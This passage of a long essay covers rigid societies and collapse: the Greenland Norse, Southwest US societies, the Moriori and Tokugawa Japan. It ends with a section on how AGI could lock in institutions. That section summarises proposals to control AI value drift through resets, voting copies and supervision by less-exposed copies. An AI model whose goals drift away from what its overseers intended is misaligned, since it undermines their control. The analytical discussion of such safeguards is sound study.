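But livestock could never have fed them. In a computer model of Norse farms that Dugmore and colleagues describe, the animals failed to meet a household's minimum needs under every realistic set of assumptions. A farmer who slaughtered most of a herd to get through a cold spell probably needed three to five years to rebuild it. The supply of migrating seals, by contrast, was practically unlimited, and a community could catch more by sending out more boats. The Eastern Settlement did this when the climate worsened, and Dugmore and colleagues believe the seal hunt played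 a critical part in its survival through the shocks of the mid-thirteenth and early fourteenth centuries.

Diamond knew that the Norse ate many seals, so this evidence doesn't refute his whole account. But it does rule out the simpler story that they kept living as they had in Scandinavia until the cold killed them. They doubled the share of their food that came from the sea, which changed their daily work as well as their meals.

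### Ivory and churches

Trade may have given the Greenlanders a better reason than pride to keep up their European connections. According to *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland*, the first settlers were probably looking for trade goods, after hunters had wiped out the walrus in Iceland. European craftsmen made walrus tusks into chess pieces, crucifixes and knife handles. Greenland had no iron and little timber, so its people traded ivory for things they could not produce.

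Ruiz-Puerta, Jarrett and colleagues (2024), in *Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic*, used ancient DNA to trace 31 walrus remains from the trade, mostly pieces of skull, to their original hunting grounds. Only two of the 11 dating from before 1120 came from the North Water, an area of open water between north-west Greenland and Canada, compared with 14 of the 20 later ones. A ship would have needed about 30 days to reach these waters and 15 to return, in a sailing season of ten weeks at most. A late return could mean missing the hay harvest, which the cattle depended on for the winter.

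The Norse had reason to continue these dangerous voyages, since Greenland had little else to sell. In 1327 it paid a crusading tax largely in ivory, worth more than the annual tax from about 4,000 Icelandic farms. But demand didn't last. Elephant ivory from Africa entered the European market in the thirteenth century, and merchants came to prefer bulk goods such as dried fish, which Greenland did not export. Regular shipping from Norway ended after the 1370s, and the last written record of the Norse in Greenland dates from 1408. *Ancient DNA reveals the chronology of walrus ivory trade from Norse Greenland* notes that archaeologists know of no walrus skull pieces from fifteenth-century Europe.

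The churches were part of the same network, since the Greenlanders paid their church taxes in ivory. Hvalsey Church stood beside a sheltered harbour that probably served as a trading post. In 2026 archaeologists confirmed another late Norse church, at Qinngua in southern Greenland, by finding a skeleton there. According to Horne (2026), in *Greenland*, it is the first such discovery in over 60 years. Madsen, who leads the project, calls churches key points in Norse society and important evidence of how power developed. A church could therefore help to hold a small community together and keep ships coming, even if it was a heavy expense.

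### Cold, drought and flooding

Researchers disagree about what the Norse had to adapt to. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* cites evidence of sustained cooling from the mid-thirteenth century and a more variable climate from the early fifteenth. Dugmore and colleagues emphasise unpredictability. In the early fourteenth century, unusually warm and unusually cold spells alternated, beyond anything the settlers had experienced. Madsen also stresses instability, and told Shea that the worst of the Little Ice Age came after the Norse had gone.

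Drought may have mattered more than cold. Sediment from a lake beside a former Norse farm shows a long drying trend that peaked in the sixteenth century, but no substantial change in temperature during the settlement. Dry summers reduce hay harvests, and TheScienceBreaker's *Drought may have prompted the Vikings departure from Greenland* reports that a drought in 2008 halved hay production in southern Greenland. Unlike farmers today, the Norse couldn't import hay to make up a shortage.

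The sea was also rising. A growing ice sheet presses down the land beneath it, and its gravity pulls the nearby ocean towards it, so the sea can rise along its coast even as the climate cools. *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment* (2023) models a local rise of about 3 metres, enough to flood 204 square kilometres. State of the Planet, a climate news site at Columbia University, suggests that flooded or salty fields could have led the Norse to eat more seafood.

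This uncertainty makes it hard to call the Norse response rigid. Hunting more seals made sense if hay was failing because of drought or flooding, but if storms and sea ice were the main danger, it put more people in boats when the sea was dangerous.

### Where adaptation stopped

Dugmore and colleagues argue that the Greenlanders' success at hunting seals created a weakness that later helped to destroy them. The hunt took place in the outer fjords, far from most farms, and needed most of the community's boats and able-bodied crew. The hunters had to bring heavy loads of meat home through drifting ice. As the settlement came to depend on this hunt, a single accident could do more damage. The North Atlantic also became stormier after about 1425.

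Icelandic annals record that in 1379 the *Skrælings*, the Norse name for the Inuit, killed 18 Greenlanders and captured two boys. Dugmore and colleagues calculate that, if the account is accurate, the Norse may have lost as much as 5 per cent of their active hunters in the raid. But according to Shea, archaeologists have found no physical evidence of fighting.

The strongest evidence of rigidity is that the Norse rarely hunted ringed seals, whose bones are far less common at Norse sites than at Inuit ones. Ringed seals stay under the winter ice and come up at breathing holes, so the Norse could have hunted them in winter without disrupting their work in other seasons. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since Norse objects appear at Inuit sites from about 1250 onwards, and Ruiz-Puerta and colleagues think that the two peoples met regularly in the far north and may have traded.

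Hunting on the ice required complicated equipment and skills that the Norse would probably have had to learn from friendly Inuit. There is no genetic evidence that the two peoples intermarried much. Dugmore and colleagues suggest that the Norse may have found the heathen Inuit too alien to imitate, especially once the Inuit had become dangerous rivals. They also suggest that the solidarity that made communal hunting possible made it harder to learn from outsiders. In Lustick's terms, the Greenlanders may have been on a local maximum. They could expand their seal hunt in small steps, but becoming ice hunters would have meant reorganising their lives while already short of food.

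The Norse were therefore flexible about what they ate but much less so about whom they learned from and how they lived. It is hard to show that this inflexibility killed them, because nobody knows whether hunting ringed seals would have saved a small settlement that had lost its trade with Europe, or whether the Inuit would have agreed to teach them. McGovern now draws a gloomier lesson than he did in his dissertation. He says that a people can be adaptable and resilient "and you go extinct anyway".

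### The rigidity trap

Dugmore and colleagues say that the Greenlanders' way of life became a "rigidity trap". The term comes from resilience theory, which began in ecology and is about how much disturbance a system can absorb while keeping the same basic structure. A standard example is a forest where rangers put out every small fire. Dead wood builds up, and when a fire eventually gets out of control, it is much larger than the ones they put out.

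A society in a rigidity trap is highly connected, so its parts depend on one another and cannot easily change separately. It also has effective social controls. The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues wrote that in such a system "any novelty is either smothered or sees its inventor ejected". These controls keep the society going for a while after its arrangements stop suiting its circumstances, but problems accumulate and the eventual change is harsh.

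*Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest* (Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues, 2008) tested this idea on three farming societies. The Mimbres lived in what is now New Mexico, the people of the Mesa Verde region lived mainly in Colorado and Utah, and the Hohokam built large irrigation canals around present-day Phoenix, Arizona. All three societies had a long-established way of life that ended, and the archaeologists asked whether the end was worse where society had been more rigid.

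The researchers could not observe attitudes to change, so they used three kinds of physical evidence. They judged integration by how many people lived in large settlements and shared public buildings. They judged hierarchy by unequal houses and burials, and by walls that kept people out of public places, and conformity by how uniform the pottery and houses were. They measured the severity of the ending by the number of people affected, displacement, cultural change, ill health and violence. Most scores ran from 1 (lowest of the three societies) to 3 (highest), with ties in between.

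| | Mimbres | Mesa Verde | Hohokam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period before the change | 1000–1130 | 1200–1300 | 1150–1450 |
| People in the core area | 2,700 | 15,000–19,500 | 20,000–30,000 |
| Average score for integration | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Average score for hierarchy | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Average score for conformity | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Rigidity overall | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Severity of the change | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

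Among these three societies, the more rigid ones had more severe collapses. Many Mimbres people left their villages for small hamlets nearby, and people reoccupied some of the villages within a century. In the core of the Mesa Verde region, about 10,000 people remained in 1260 and almost none in 1280. Attackers had killed at least 41 people at one village, and a major drought had struck. The Hohokam stayed as conditions worsened. Skeletons from one large site show anaemia, bone loss and shortened lives, and by 1450 the canal system was no longer in use.

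Hegmon and colleagues suggest several reasons why the Hohokam stayed. Their regional trading network had broken up, so they probably had few contacts elsewhere who could take them in. Their canals, which watered more than 16,000 acres, depended on natural reefs in the river and could not be moved. Hunger may also have discouraged experiments. Suppose a family needs 10 sacks of grain a year and its old method reliably yields 11. A new method that yields 20 sacks in three years out of four and 4 in the other would average 16, but the family might not survive the first bad year. Rogers's model assumes that experimenting sets people back by a fixed amount. People near starvation may die from such a setback, so a society could become more rigid just as its need for change grows.

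### What three cases can establish

The match between rigidity and severity is weaker evidence than it looks. Three societies can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings would still agree one time in six. The archaeologists also knew how each society had ended when they chose the measures and assigned the scores.

Size may explain part of the match between severity and rigidity. A society scores higher on severity if more people were affected, and higher on rigidity if its settlements were larger. The Hohokam had the most people and the largest settlements, and the Mimbres had the fewest people and the smallest settlements. A larger society would tend to score higher on both scales even if it were no more resistant to change.

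The Hohokam's high overall score comes from integration and hierarchy. On conformity, the measure closest to the suppression of novelty, they score below Mesa Verde and about level with the Mimbres. Integration and hierarchy may well make change difficult, but Hegmon and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy can also impose a reform quickly. The study is better evidence that large, unequal and tightly connected societies end painfully than that conformist ones do.

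The difference in severity between the Hohokam and Mesa Verde is also fragile. Three of the ten severity measures have no Hohokam score. On the seven that cover all three societies, the Hohokam average 2.4 and Mesa Verde 2.3, so changing one score by one point could reverse their order.

The study still improves on a single story of collapse, because it states its measures so that others can dispute them, and it makes the rigidity trap easier to test on other societies. *The human experience of social transformation* (Hegmon and Peeples 2018) expanded the comparison to 18 cases, but shifted the focus from the causes of collapse to how people experienced it.

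### Migration, survival and hindsight

Many archaeologists object to the idea of collapse itself. The best-known collection of their arguments is *Questioning Collapse* (2010), which the anthropologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee edited partly as a reply to Diamond. Its contributors argue that popular accounts mistake political change or migration for the death of a people and blame the supposed victims for choosing badly.

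An abandoned village can be evidence of flexibility rather than failure. Many of Mesa Verde's inhabitants moved south, where they helped to found the Pueblo societies whose descendants live in the region today. Hegmon and colleagues count emigration as a sign of severity, and it surely was severe for the people who had to leave their homes, but it was also a way of adapting. The people of Mesa Verde gave up their old villages and forms of worship and survived, while many of the Hohokam stayed and suffered.

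Peoples and cultures also outlive their governments. Kemp (2025) notes in *Goliath's Curse* that about 10 million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Inca Empire. People can also experience the same collapse very differently. A woman born in Roman Britain in 360 could have seen its towns, coinage and army disappear by the time she was 60, while an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed little change except in who collected taxes. Kemp still thinks "collapse" is a useful word when government, economy and population all break down quickly and do not recover, but he reports that most states did not end this way.

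The objection about migration is harder to apply to Greenland. Descendants of the Norse settlers still live in Iceland and the Faroe Islands, but in Greenland researchers have found Norse DNA only in old bones. Madsen thinks young people probably left on any ship that would take them. McGovern doubts many escaped, because well-informed Europeans did not know what had happened to the colony. Jette Arneborg, who worked on the isotope study, told Shea there are no clues about how people might have left.

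Explanations of collapse also benefit from hindsight. According to the timeline that Ruiz-Puerta and colleagues compiled, the population of the Eastern Settlement peaked around 1380, more than a century after the climate began to worsen. A visitor in that year could have credited the colony's survival to its churches, solidarity and communal seal hunts. Writers now cite those same features as causes of its end because they know it was empty 70 years later. Dugmore and colleagues are more careful than most, since they call the future that the Norse failed to anticipate "unknowable". But if researchers can recognise a rigidity trap only in hindsight, the concept is of little use as a warning.

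### The survivors nobody counts

Even if every collapsed society in the books had been rigid, this would not show that rigidity causes collapse, because writers choose these societies for their collapse and seldom look for equally rigid ones that survived. The invented figures below illustrate how misleading this selection can be.

| | Collapsed | Survived | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
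| 900 rigid societies | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| 100 flexible societies | 10 | 90 | 10% |

In this example rigidity makes no difference, yet 90 per cent of the collapsed societies were rigid because most societies were. A historian who studied only the collapses would see a strong pattern, but would also need the figures in the middle column to find out whether rigidity is dangerous.

Stories about ruins attract more readers than stories about places where life went on. Hegmon and Peeples mention that Barack Obama reportedly admired Diamond's *Collapse* and discussed climate policy when asked about the end of civilisations. Their own 2008 comparison also covers only societies that came to an end, three in all, so it can suggest that rigid societies end more painfully, but not that they end more often or sooner. Hegmon and colleagues go further and conclude that rigidity may delay change "but not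 forever", though they could hardly have found otherwise, because they chose the three cases on the basis that change had come.

Iceland is the obvious comparison for Greenland. Its settlers had the same ancestry, religion and style of farming, and they also did great damage to their environment. Erosion has probably removed about 20,000 square kilometres of Iceland's soil cover since people arrived. Epidemics, famines and volcanic eruptions killed many Icelanders, but Iceland recovered each time. It had 10 to 15 times as many people as Greenland, and it could supply fish when European merchants wanted it. These advantages may explain its survival better than any greater willingness to change. Diamond could reply that conservatism was fatal in Greenland but not in Iceland because Greenland's conditions were harsher. That is plausible, but it means the danger depends on how well a custom fits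 its surroundings as well as on how rigidly people keep it.

The Inuit moved with the seasons and the animals, but they hunted with methods their ancestors had developed over thousands of years in the Arctic, and they did not take up Norse cattle farming. If the climate had become warm enough for cattle to flourish and too warm for dependable winter ice, later writers might have blamed the Inuit for refusing to learn from the Norse.

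## Absolute rules that met a new power: the Moriori and Tokugawa Japan

The Greenland Norse left no record of any debate about changing their ways, but survivors among the Moriori, the first people of the Chatham Islands, later wrote down what they remembered of theirs. In 1836, after invaders had landed, about a thousand Moriori met to decide whether to keep their law against killing. They kept it, and within 30 years their numbers had fallen by nine-tenths. When American warships arrived in Japan in 1853, the country's rulers had to decide whether to keep their restrictions on foreign contact. They gave way and lost power 15 years later, but Japan remained independent.

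### Nunuku's law

The Chathams lie about 700 kilometres south-east of Wellington (Davis and Solomon, *Moriori*). Polynesians settled them between 1000 and 1400, and contact with New Zealand ceased about 600 years ago. The fullest account of Moriori tradition is in the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), which contains the Moriori's own history and a second account they agreed on with the Crown.

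In this tradition, the earliest islanders lived in peace, but later migrants brought old quarrels, and killing and cannibalism broke out. An elder named Nunuku-whenua came between the two sides during a battle and ordered them never to kill again. They could still fight with wooden staffs, but had to stop when someone drew blood. He laid a curse on anyone who disobeyed.

RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, describes how each generation renewed the law. A father took his son to a sacred altar, handed him the old weapons kept there and explained what they were for. The boy then put them back. The Moriori believed that their covenant had given the gods all power over life and death, so no chief or council had the authority to repeal the law. It allowed no exceptions, even for self-defence.

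The Moriori seem to have kept the law well, and they ostracised people known to have broken it. An article held by the National Library of New Zealand mentions skeletons with signs of violent death, but some of these people may have died before Nunuku's time.

In other ways the Moriori were inventive. Sweet potatoes would not grow in the cool climate, so they managed groves of kopi trees for their nuts. They had no trees large enough for canoes, so they built boats from flax stalks and kelp. The sea washed through the hull, which made the boats hard to capsize. They also gave up most distinctions of rank.

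The law suited a population of two or three thousand on remote islands, where a feud could have continued for generations. People lost little by obeying it as long as everyone else did too.

### The invasion of 1835

In 1791 the crew of a British ship shot a Moriori man dead after a misunderstanding over a fishing net. The Moriori responded with a peaceful change to their customs, resolving to greet future visitors with a garland of green leaves on a long staff. Sealers and whalers came next and nearly wiped out the seals, which had given the islanders food and winter clothing. The historian Andrew Piper reports an estimate that contact with outsiders had led to about 400 Moriori deaths by the early 1830s.

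Visitors also spread the news that the islanders were peaceful, and it reached Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, two Māori tribes living around Wellington. Other Māori had driven them from their homeland in Taranaki during the musket wars, which followed the arrival of European guns. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, part of New Zealand's official encyclopedia, says that some of them proposed moving to the Chathams because they understood that food was plentiful there and the people would not fight. Nunuku's law, which had protected the Moriori from one another, now made them attractive to invaders. Brett (2015), in *'The miserable remnant of this ill-used people'*, argues that contact with Britain and Australia had also given Māori the weapons and the racial ideas behind what followed.

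About 900 men, women and children came in two voyages of a British ship. The first group, of about 470, landed on 17 November 1835, and most of them were sick. The historian Michael King writes in New Zealand Geographic's *Moriori, a pride reborn* that the Moriori nursed and fed them. The second group arrived on 5 December. The newcomers then walked across the land to claim it by their own custom, and killed the few Moriori who resisted.

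Early in 1836 the Moriori gathered at Te Awapatiki, a sacred meeting place, and argued for three days. The young men wanted to fight. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, urged them to obey Nunuku's law, and the meeting decided to offer the newcomers peace and a share of the land. In the account on the website Virtual New Zealand, the elders say that the law was "not a strategy for survival, to be varied as conditions changed". The wording is probably a modern writer's, but it fits the older accounts, in which the elders appealed to ancient belief and did not claim that peace would work.

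The invaders attacked as soon as the Moriori returned to their villages. They killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest, forbidding them to marry or have children. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Te Manutukutuku Issue 53* (2001) puts the population before the invasion at about 1,600. The tribunal investigates claims that the Crown has broken its 1840 treaty with Māori. The other figures in the table come from the New Zealand Government's deed.

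| Year | Moriori on the islands |
|---|---|
| Before 1791 | at least 2,000 |
| 1835 | about 1,600 |
| 1848 | fewer than 300 |
| 1861 | 160 |
| 1870 | about 90 |
| 1901 | 31 |

The killings of 1835 and 1836 account for about a fifth of the fall in the Moriori population between 1835 and 1861. Most of the fall came later, through overwork, further killings, the ban on having children and an illness of deep despair that the Moriori called *kongenge*. In 1862 survivors sent the governor a petition that named the dead. They put two crosses beside the names of those the invaders had killed and eaten, and one beside the names of those who had died of despair or other causes.

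The British authorities share the blame for these later deaths. In 1836 James Busby, Britain's representative in New Zealand, warned officials in New South Wales that the invaders would probably exterminate or enslave the Moriori, but the officials did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but posted no official there until the mid-1850s, and slavery ended only in the 1860s. The Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown could have intervened earlier, and that many people died because it did not.

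### Could the Moriori have won?

The Moriori outnumbered the invaders by almost two to one. A simple formula for estimating what such an advantage is worth comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who studied battles during the First World War. If everyone on each side can shoot at everyone on the other, the two sides are evenly matched when

*aA*² = *bB*²,

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of fighters, and *a* and *b* are how effective each fighter is. If the same share of both populations could fight, each invader would have had to be about three times as effective as each Moriori to make the sides even. Before the second group landed, the figure would have been about 12.

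The formula overstates the Moriori's chances. They lived in scattered villages that the invaders could attack one at a time, so they would seldom have had their full numbers in one place. The invaders had guns and years of experience in war, while no living Moriori had fought in one. The best time to attack was the first 18 days, but this would have meant killing sick guests who had not yet harmed anyone. By the time the council met, all 900 had landed and recovered.

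Other peoples fought and still lost nearly everything. Aboriginal Tasmanians had no law like Nunuku's and fought British settlers hard during the 1820s. Their population fell from several thousand before colonisation to about 200 by the mid-1830s, and the British deported these survivors to Flinders Island.

The Moriori might have had a better chance if they had prepared earlier. Mainland tribes that acquired muskets could often hold off neighbours who already had them. A people willing to fight could have tried to buy guns from the sealers who had been visiting the Chathams for about 30 years, and a reputation for using them might have persuaded the two tribes to go elsewhere. The law may therefore have done more damage in the decades before 1835 than at the council of 1836, by which time every choice was bad. Still, given how badly the chosen course turned out, even a small chance of winning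 was probably worth taking if the aim was to save lives.

### What the Moriori kept

The Moriori survived as a people, although newspapers announced their extinction in 1933 when Tommy Solomon died. He was the last person with only Moriori ancestors, but he had children, and other families had Moriori ancestry. Many people hid this ancestry, partly because schools taught that the Moriori were an inferior race. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that negotiates treaty settlements, lists 872 adults and 860 children as registered members.

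The Moriori political order did not survive. Slavery broke up their communities, and in 1870 the Native Land Court awarded more than 97 per cent of the main island to Māori. Moriori told the court that nobody could have conquered them, since they had not fought, but the court applied Māori custom, which recognised conquest. Moriori had obeyed their law by not resisting, and Toenga, one of the Māori claimants, used this to support his claim, testifying that the original inhabitants had never opposed his possession of the land.

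The law survived better than anything else. The Moriori language had died out by about 1900, but Solomon taught his children the virtue of Nunuku's law. When the Moriori opened a new meeting house in 2005, their elders and children performed the ceremony of the weapons together. In 2024 the World Future Council, a foundation that promotes good policies, recognised the covenant, according to RNZ's *A commitment to non-violence 600 years strong* (2024).

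The deed that Moriori and the Crown signed in 2020 includes an apology, NZ$18 million and the transfer of eight sites. It took legal effect in February 2022, according to National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures*. The Chatham branch of Ngāti Mutunga also has grievances against the Crown. The New Zealand Government's *Advancing Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri settlement* (2026) describes a bill that would give it an apology and NZ$18 million in total. That bill passed its first reading in September 2026. The Government's *Progressing shared redress between Moriori and Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri* (2026) reports that a second bill, which would make the two peoples joint owners of the bed of the islands' great lagoon, passed its first reading the same month.

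In the deed, the Moriori say that they do not consider themselves a conquered people, because their ancestors kept the covenant. If the survival of values is what matters, the council of 1836 succeeded where a victory in battle would have failed, since winning would have required breaking the law. But this is the judgement of the survivors' descendants, and most of the people who suffered for the decision left no descendants. The revival also depended on outsiders. British law eventually ended the slavery, and much of what is known about Moriori culture comes from the notes of a European farmer, Alexander Shand. If the islands had stayed isolated after 1836, the covenant might have disappeared along with the people who kept it.

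### Seclusion in Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed in the emperor's name, took power in 1603 after more than a century of civil war. They feared that Christian converts would be loyal to foreign powers, and that regional lords would grow rich and well armed through foreign trade. Between 1633 and 1639 they issued edicts that banned Japanese people from going abroad, set the death penalty for those who returned, and shut out the Portuguese. When a Portuguese delegation came in 1640 to ask for trade to resume, the authorities executed 61 of its members.

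Japan was never completely closed. Dutch merchants could trade from Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, and Chinese merchants could trade from the town itself. Three regional domains handled relations with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people of the north. The Dutch had to report world news to the shogunate regularly. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the restrictions on foreign books, and Japanese scholars went on to study medicine, astronomy and gunnery from Dutch texts. The historian Ronald Toby has argued that the shoguns aimed to control foreign relations rather than end them. The Japanese word for the policy, *sakoku* or "closed country", dates only from 1801.

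For two centuries the policy seemed to work. No foreign power invaded, and after a largely Christian rebellion in 1637 and 1638, Japan had no major war at home. By the early nineteenth century, officials were defending seclusion as ancestral law, although it had begun as a set of responses to particular dangers.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

The Portuguese brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then largely abandoned guns and returned to the sword, partly because a peasant with a gun could kill a trained samurai from a distance. If he was right, Japan deliberately gave up its most effective weapon and lived safely without it until foreigners returned with better ones.

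Historians of Japan have disputed this account. The shogunate restricted who could make guns but did not abolish them, and regional lords kept them in their armouries. David Howell describes farmers using guns to protect crops from wild boar and deer. In some domains, villagers owned more guns than samurai.

A simpler explanation is that Japan stopped improving its guns because it had no wars. European states fought one another constantly and replaced the matchlock, which a soldier fired with a burning cord, first with the flintlock and then with the percussion lock. Most Japanese guns were still matchlocks in the early nineteenth century. Peace could produce this gap without any law, because an army with nobody to fight doesn't find out that its weapons are out of date. Similarly, copiers in Whitehead and Richerson's model stop checking their surroundings during a long calm.

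### The arrival of the Americans

Japan's rulers had plenty of warning. In 1825 the shogunate ordered coastal officials to fire on foreign ships without hesitation. In 1842, after learning that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War, it ordered them instead to give the ships food and fuel and send them away. The king of the Netherlands advised the shogun in 1844 to open the country, but the shogunate replied that ancestral law forbade it. In 1852 the Dutch reported that an American expedition was on its way.

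Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers. He delivered a letter from the American president asking for trade, supplies for ships and good treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and said he would come back for an answer. Japan had more than 30 million people, so Perry could not have conquered it. But its coastal guns could not match his, and the shogun's capital, Edo (now Tokyo), depended on food shipped by sea.

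The shogunate's chief councillor, Abe Masahiro, took the unusual step of asking the regional lords for advice. The lords disagreed among themselves, and the request made the government look weak. Perry returned in February 1854 with a larger fleet, and in March the shogunate signed a treaty opening two ports to American ships. In 1858 it signed a much broader trade treaty without the emperor's approval. The treaty exempted Americans from Japanese courts and limited Japan's control over its own tariffs.

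Opponents rallied to the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians". Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, attacked foreigners, and Western warships bombarded both domains in 1863 and 1864. The domains' leaders concluded that they could not expel the foreigners by force, bought modern ships and rifles from them, and turned against the shogunate. It fell in 1868 in a civil war that killed roughly 8,000 people.

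The victors had fought under the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians", but they kept only the first half. Within five years the new government had abolished the domains, opened a railway and introduced conscription. It soon abolished the privileges of the samurai, the class most of its leaders came from. Japan kept its independence and its imperial dynasty, and foreigners lost their exemption from its courts in 1899.

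The shogunate may have fallen because it was rigid and changed too late. Under the rival hypothesis, giving up seclusion may have saved the country but destroyed the regime. The shogun's full title meant roughly "general who subdues the barbarians", and his enemies attacked him for failing to do so. The shogunate also had heavy debts and many discontented samurai, so it might have fallen even without Perry.

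### The two rules compared

| | Nunuku's law | Tokugawa seclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Time in force before the crisis | At least 500 years | About 215 years |
| Warning | 44 years of contact, but no earlier attempt to take the land | Decades of foreign visits, news from China and notice of Perry's voyage |
| Revision | No procedure, although a council could debate the law | No fixed procedure, but the shogunate could change its own edicts |
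| Power of the newcomers | 900 people with guns against about 1,600 without | A few warships against more than 30 million people with outdated guns |
| What the newcomers wanted | The land and its people's labour | Ports, supplies and trade |
| Population | Fell by nine-tenths in 26 years | Lost thousands in a civil war |
| Political order | Destroyed | Shogunate destroyed, independent state kept |
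| The rule today | Still honoured | Abandoned |

Both rules lasted a long time in conditions where their main weakness did not matter. Suppose hostile strangers reach a group of islands at random, once every 500 years on average. The chance that none arrives in a given 500 years is *e*⁻¹, or 37 per cent. Five centuries of success would therefore be weak evidence that a ban on fighting is safe, however well it prevents feuds. Isolation also hid the danger of Japan's outdated guns, but less completely, because the Dutch brought news of wars elsewhere.

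These two cases can't establish that Japan survived because its rulers could change their policy, or that the Moriori suffered because they would not change theirs. The cases were chosen by their outcome, and too much else was different. Perry wanted a treaty, so the shogunate could satisfy him by signing one. The Moriori also offered a generous compromise, but the invaders wanted all the land and had no need to bargain for it.

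The value of flexibility depends on how much better the best alternative is than the existing rule. Suppose a society facing a powerful newcomer has a 5 per cent chance of surviving if it keeps its law. If the best alternative would raise this to 80 per cent, flexibility could add 75 percentage points. If the newcomer is so strong that no alternative would raise the chance above 6 per cent, flexibility could add at most one percentage point. A far more powerful alien civilisation would be the extreme case.

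Alternatives also disappear as a crisis approaches. Around 1850 the domain of Saga, which guarded Nagasaki, began using a Dutch manual to cast iron cannon, and after Perry's first visit the shogunate used Saga's guns in new forts to defend Edo. If Japan had started when it heard about China's defeat, it would have had ten years to prepare for Perry. Instead, the work had barely begun when he first arrived, and he returned seven months later.

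## Whether AI could make rigid institutions last

Every Moriori father had to teach Nunuku's law to his son, and the shoguns depended on lords and officials with interests of their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have neither weakness and could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years. The goal might be to keep political decisions democratic, enforce a ban on certain weapons, maintain reverence for a religion, or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted.

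An institution has an even chance of lasting a million years if its yearly risk of ending averages about 1 in 1.4 million. Harper's estimate for past civilisations was 0.35 per cent a year, about 5,000 times as high. AGI would therefore have to remove almost every usual cause of failure. The three writers claim only that people with enough power and money could do this, and they say little about how likely anyone is to try.

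### Storing values without errors

A written law preserves little of what its writers thought. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about embryo screening, for example. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing minds as well as texts. If scientists learn to run a digital copy of a human brain, an institution could keep copies of its founders and consult them. Otherwise, it could store an AI system that had questioned the founders at length about how to apply their principles in difficult cases.

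A mind stored for a million years has to survive hardware faults. The simplest form of digital error correction is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose that each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in any year, which is far worse than real hardware. The institution keeps three copies and checks them once a year, resetting any copy that disagrees with the other two. The bit is then wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year, which has probability

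3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

| Copies of each bit | Yearly chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million |

Each extra pair of copies makes an error about 30 times less likely. With 31 copies, a record of a million billion bits would have a better than 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years without an error. Thirty-five copies would be enough for a billion years. Error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

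Similar methods protect calculations. Several machines carry out each step, and the most common answer is used in the next step. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as much hardware per step as one with a million.

These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy. If all 31 copies are in one building, a meteor can destroy them together. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest spreading copies of everything important across the Earth, and eventually across other planets. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

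### Acting on the values without changing them

Someone has to act on the stored values, and human officials also care about their own safety, status and families. The institution would instead use aligned AI systems, which competently pursue the intended goal and fail only by accident. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such systems, but they think people eventually could, because developers can test an AI system in many simulated situations and may learn to interpret its internal workings.

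A dominant institution would also face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It could use AI of roughly human ability and ban competing systems, so its own systems could be slow and expensive. It could also tolerate small errors. For example, an AI system that enforces a weapons ban can misjudge a few unusual cases as long as it stops every flagrant violation.

Even a system that starts out aligned may not stay that way. Error correction keeps a file intact, but an AI system has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns could alter its goals. This is value drift, and the three writers propose several ways to limit it:

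- The institution often resets its AI systems to an earlier state that it has thoroughly tested.
- For important decisions, it starts up several fresh copies of the original system, gives them the facts in different orders and lets them debate the answer.
- Many copies with slightly different experience vote, so that random drift in a few of them makes no difference.
- Systems that need long experience work under supervisors that have had less exposure to whatever might have changed them.

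An AI engineer might spend years working on a new power station, while copies of that AI that had spent only a few hours on the subject approved each design. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares consulting the original system to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

The institution would also need to distinguish drift from a sensible response to new facts. One warning sign is that a less-informed copy of the system, after hearing a fair summary of what the experienced system wants to do, objects that this would break a rule neither was ever supposed to break. Another is that copies reach different conclusions depending on which argument they heard first. If an idea keeps producing these signs, a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from that idea, or even forbid philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not recommend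 this. They also warn that constantly resetting and testing minds would seriously wrong humans, and could seriously wrong AI systems that have feelings.

### Staying dominant

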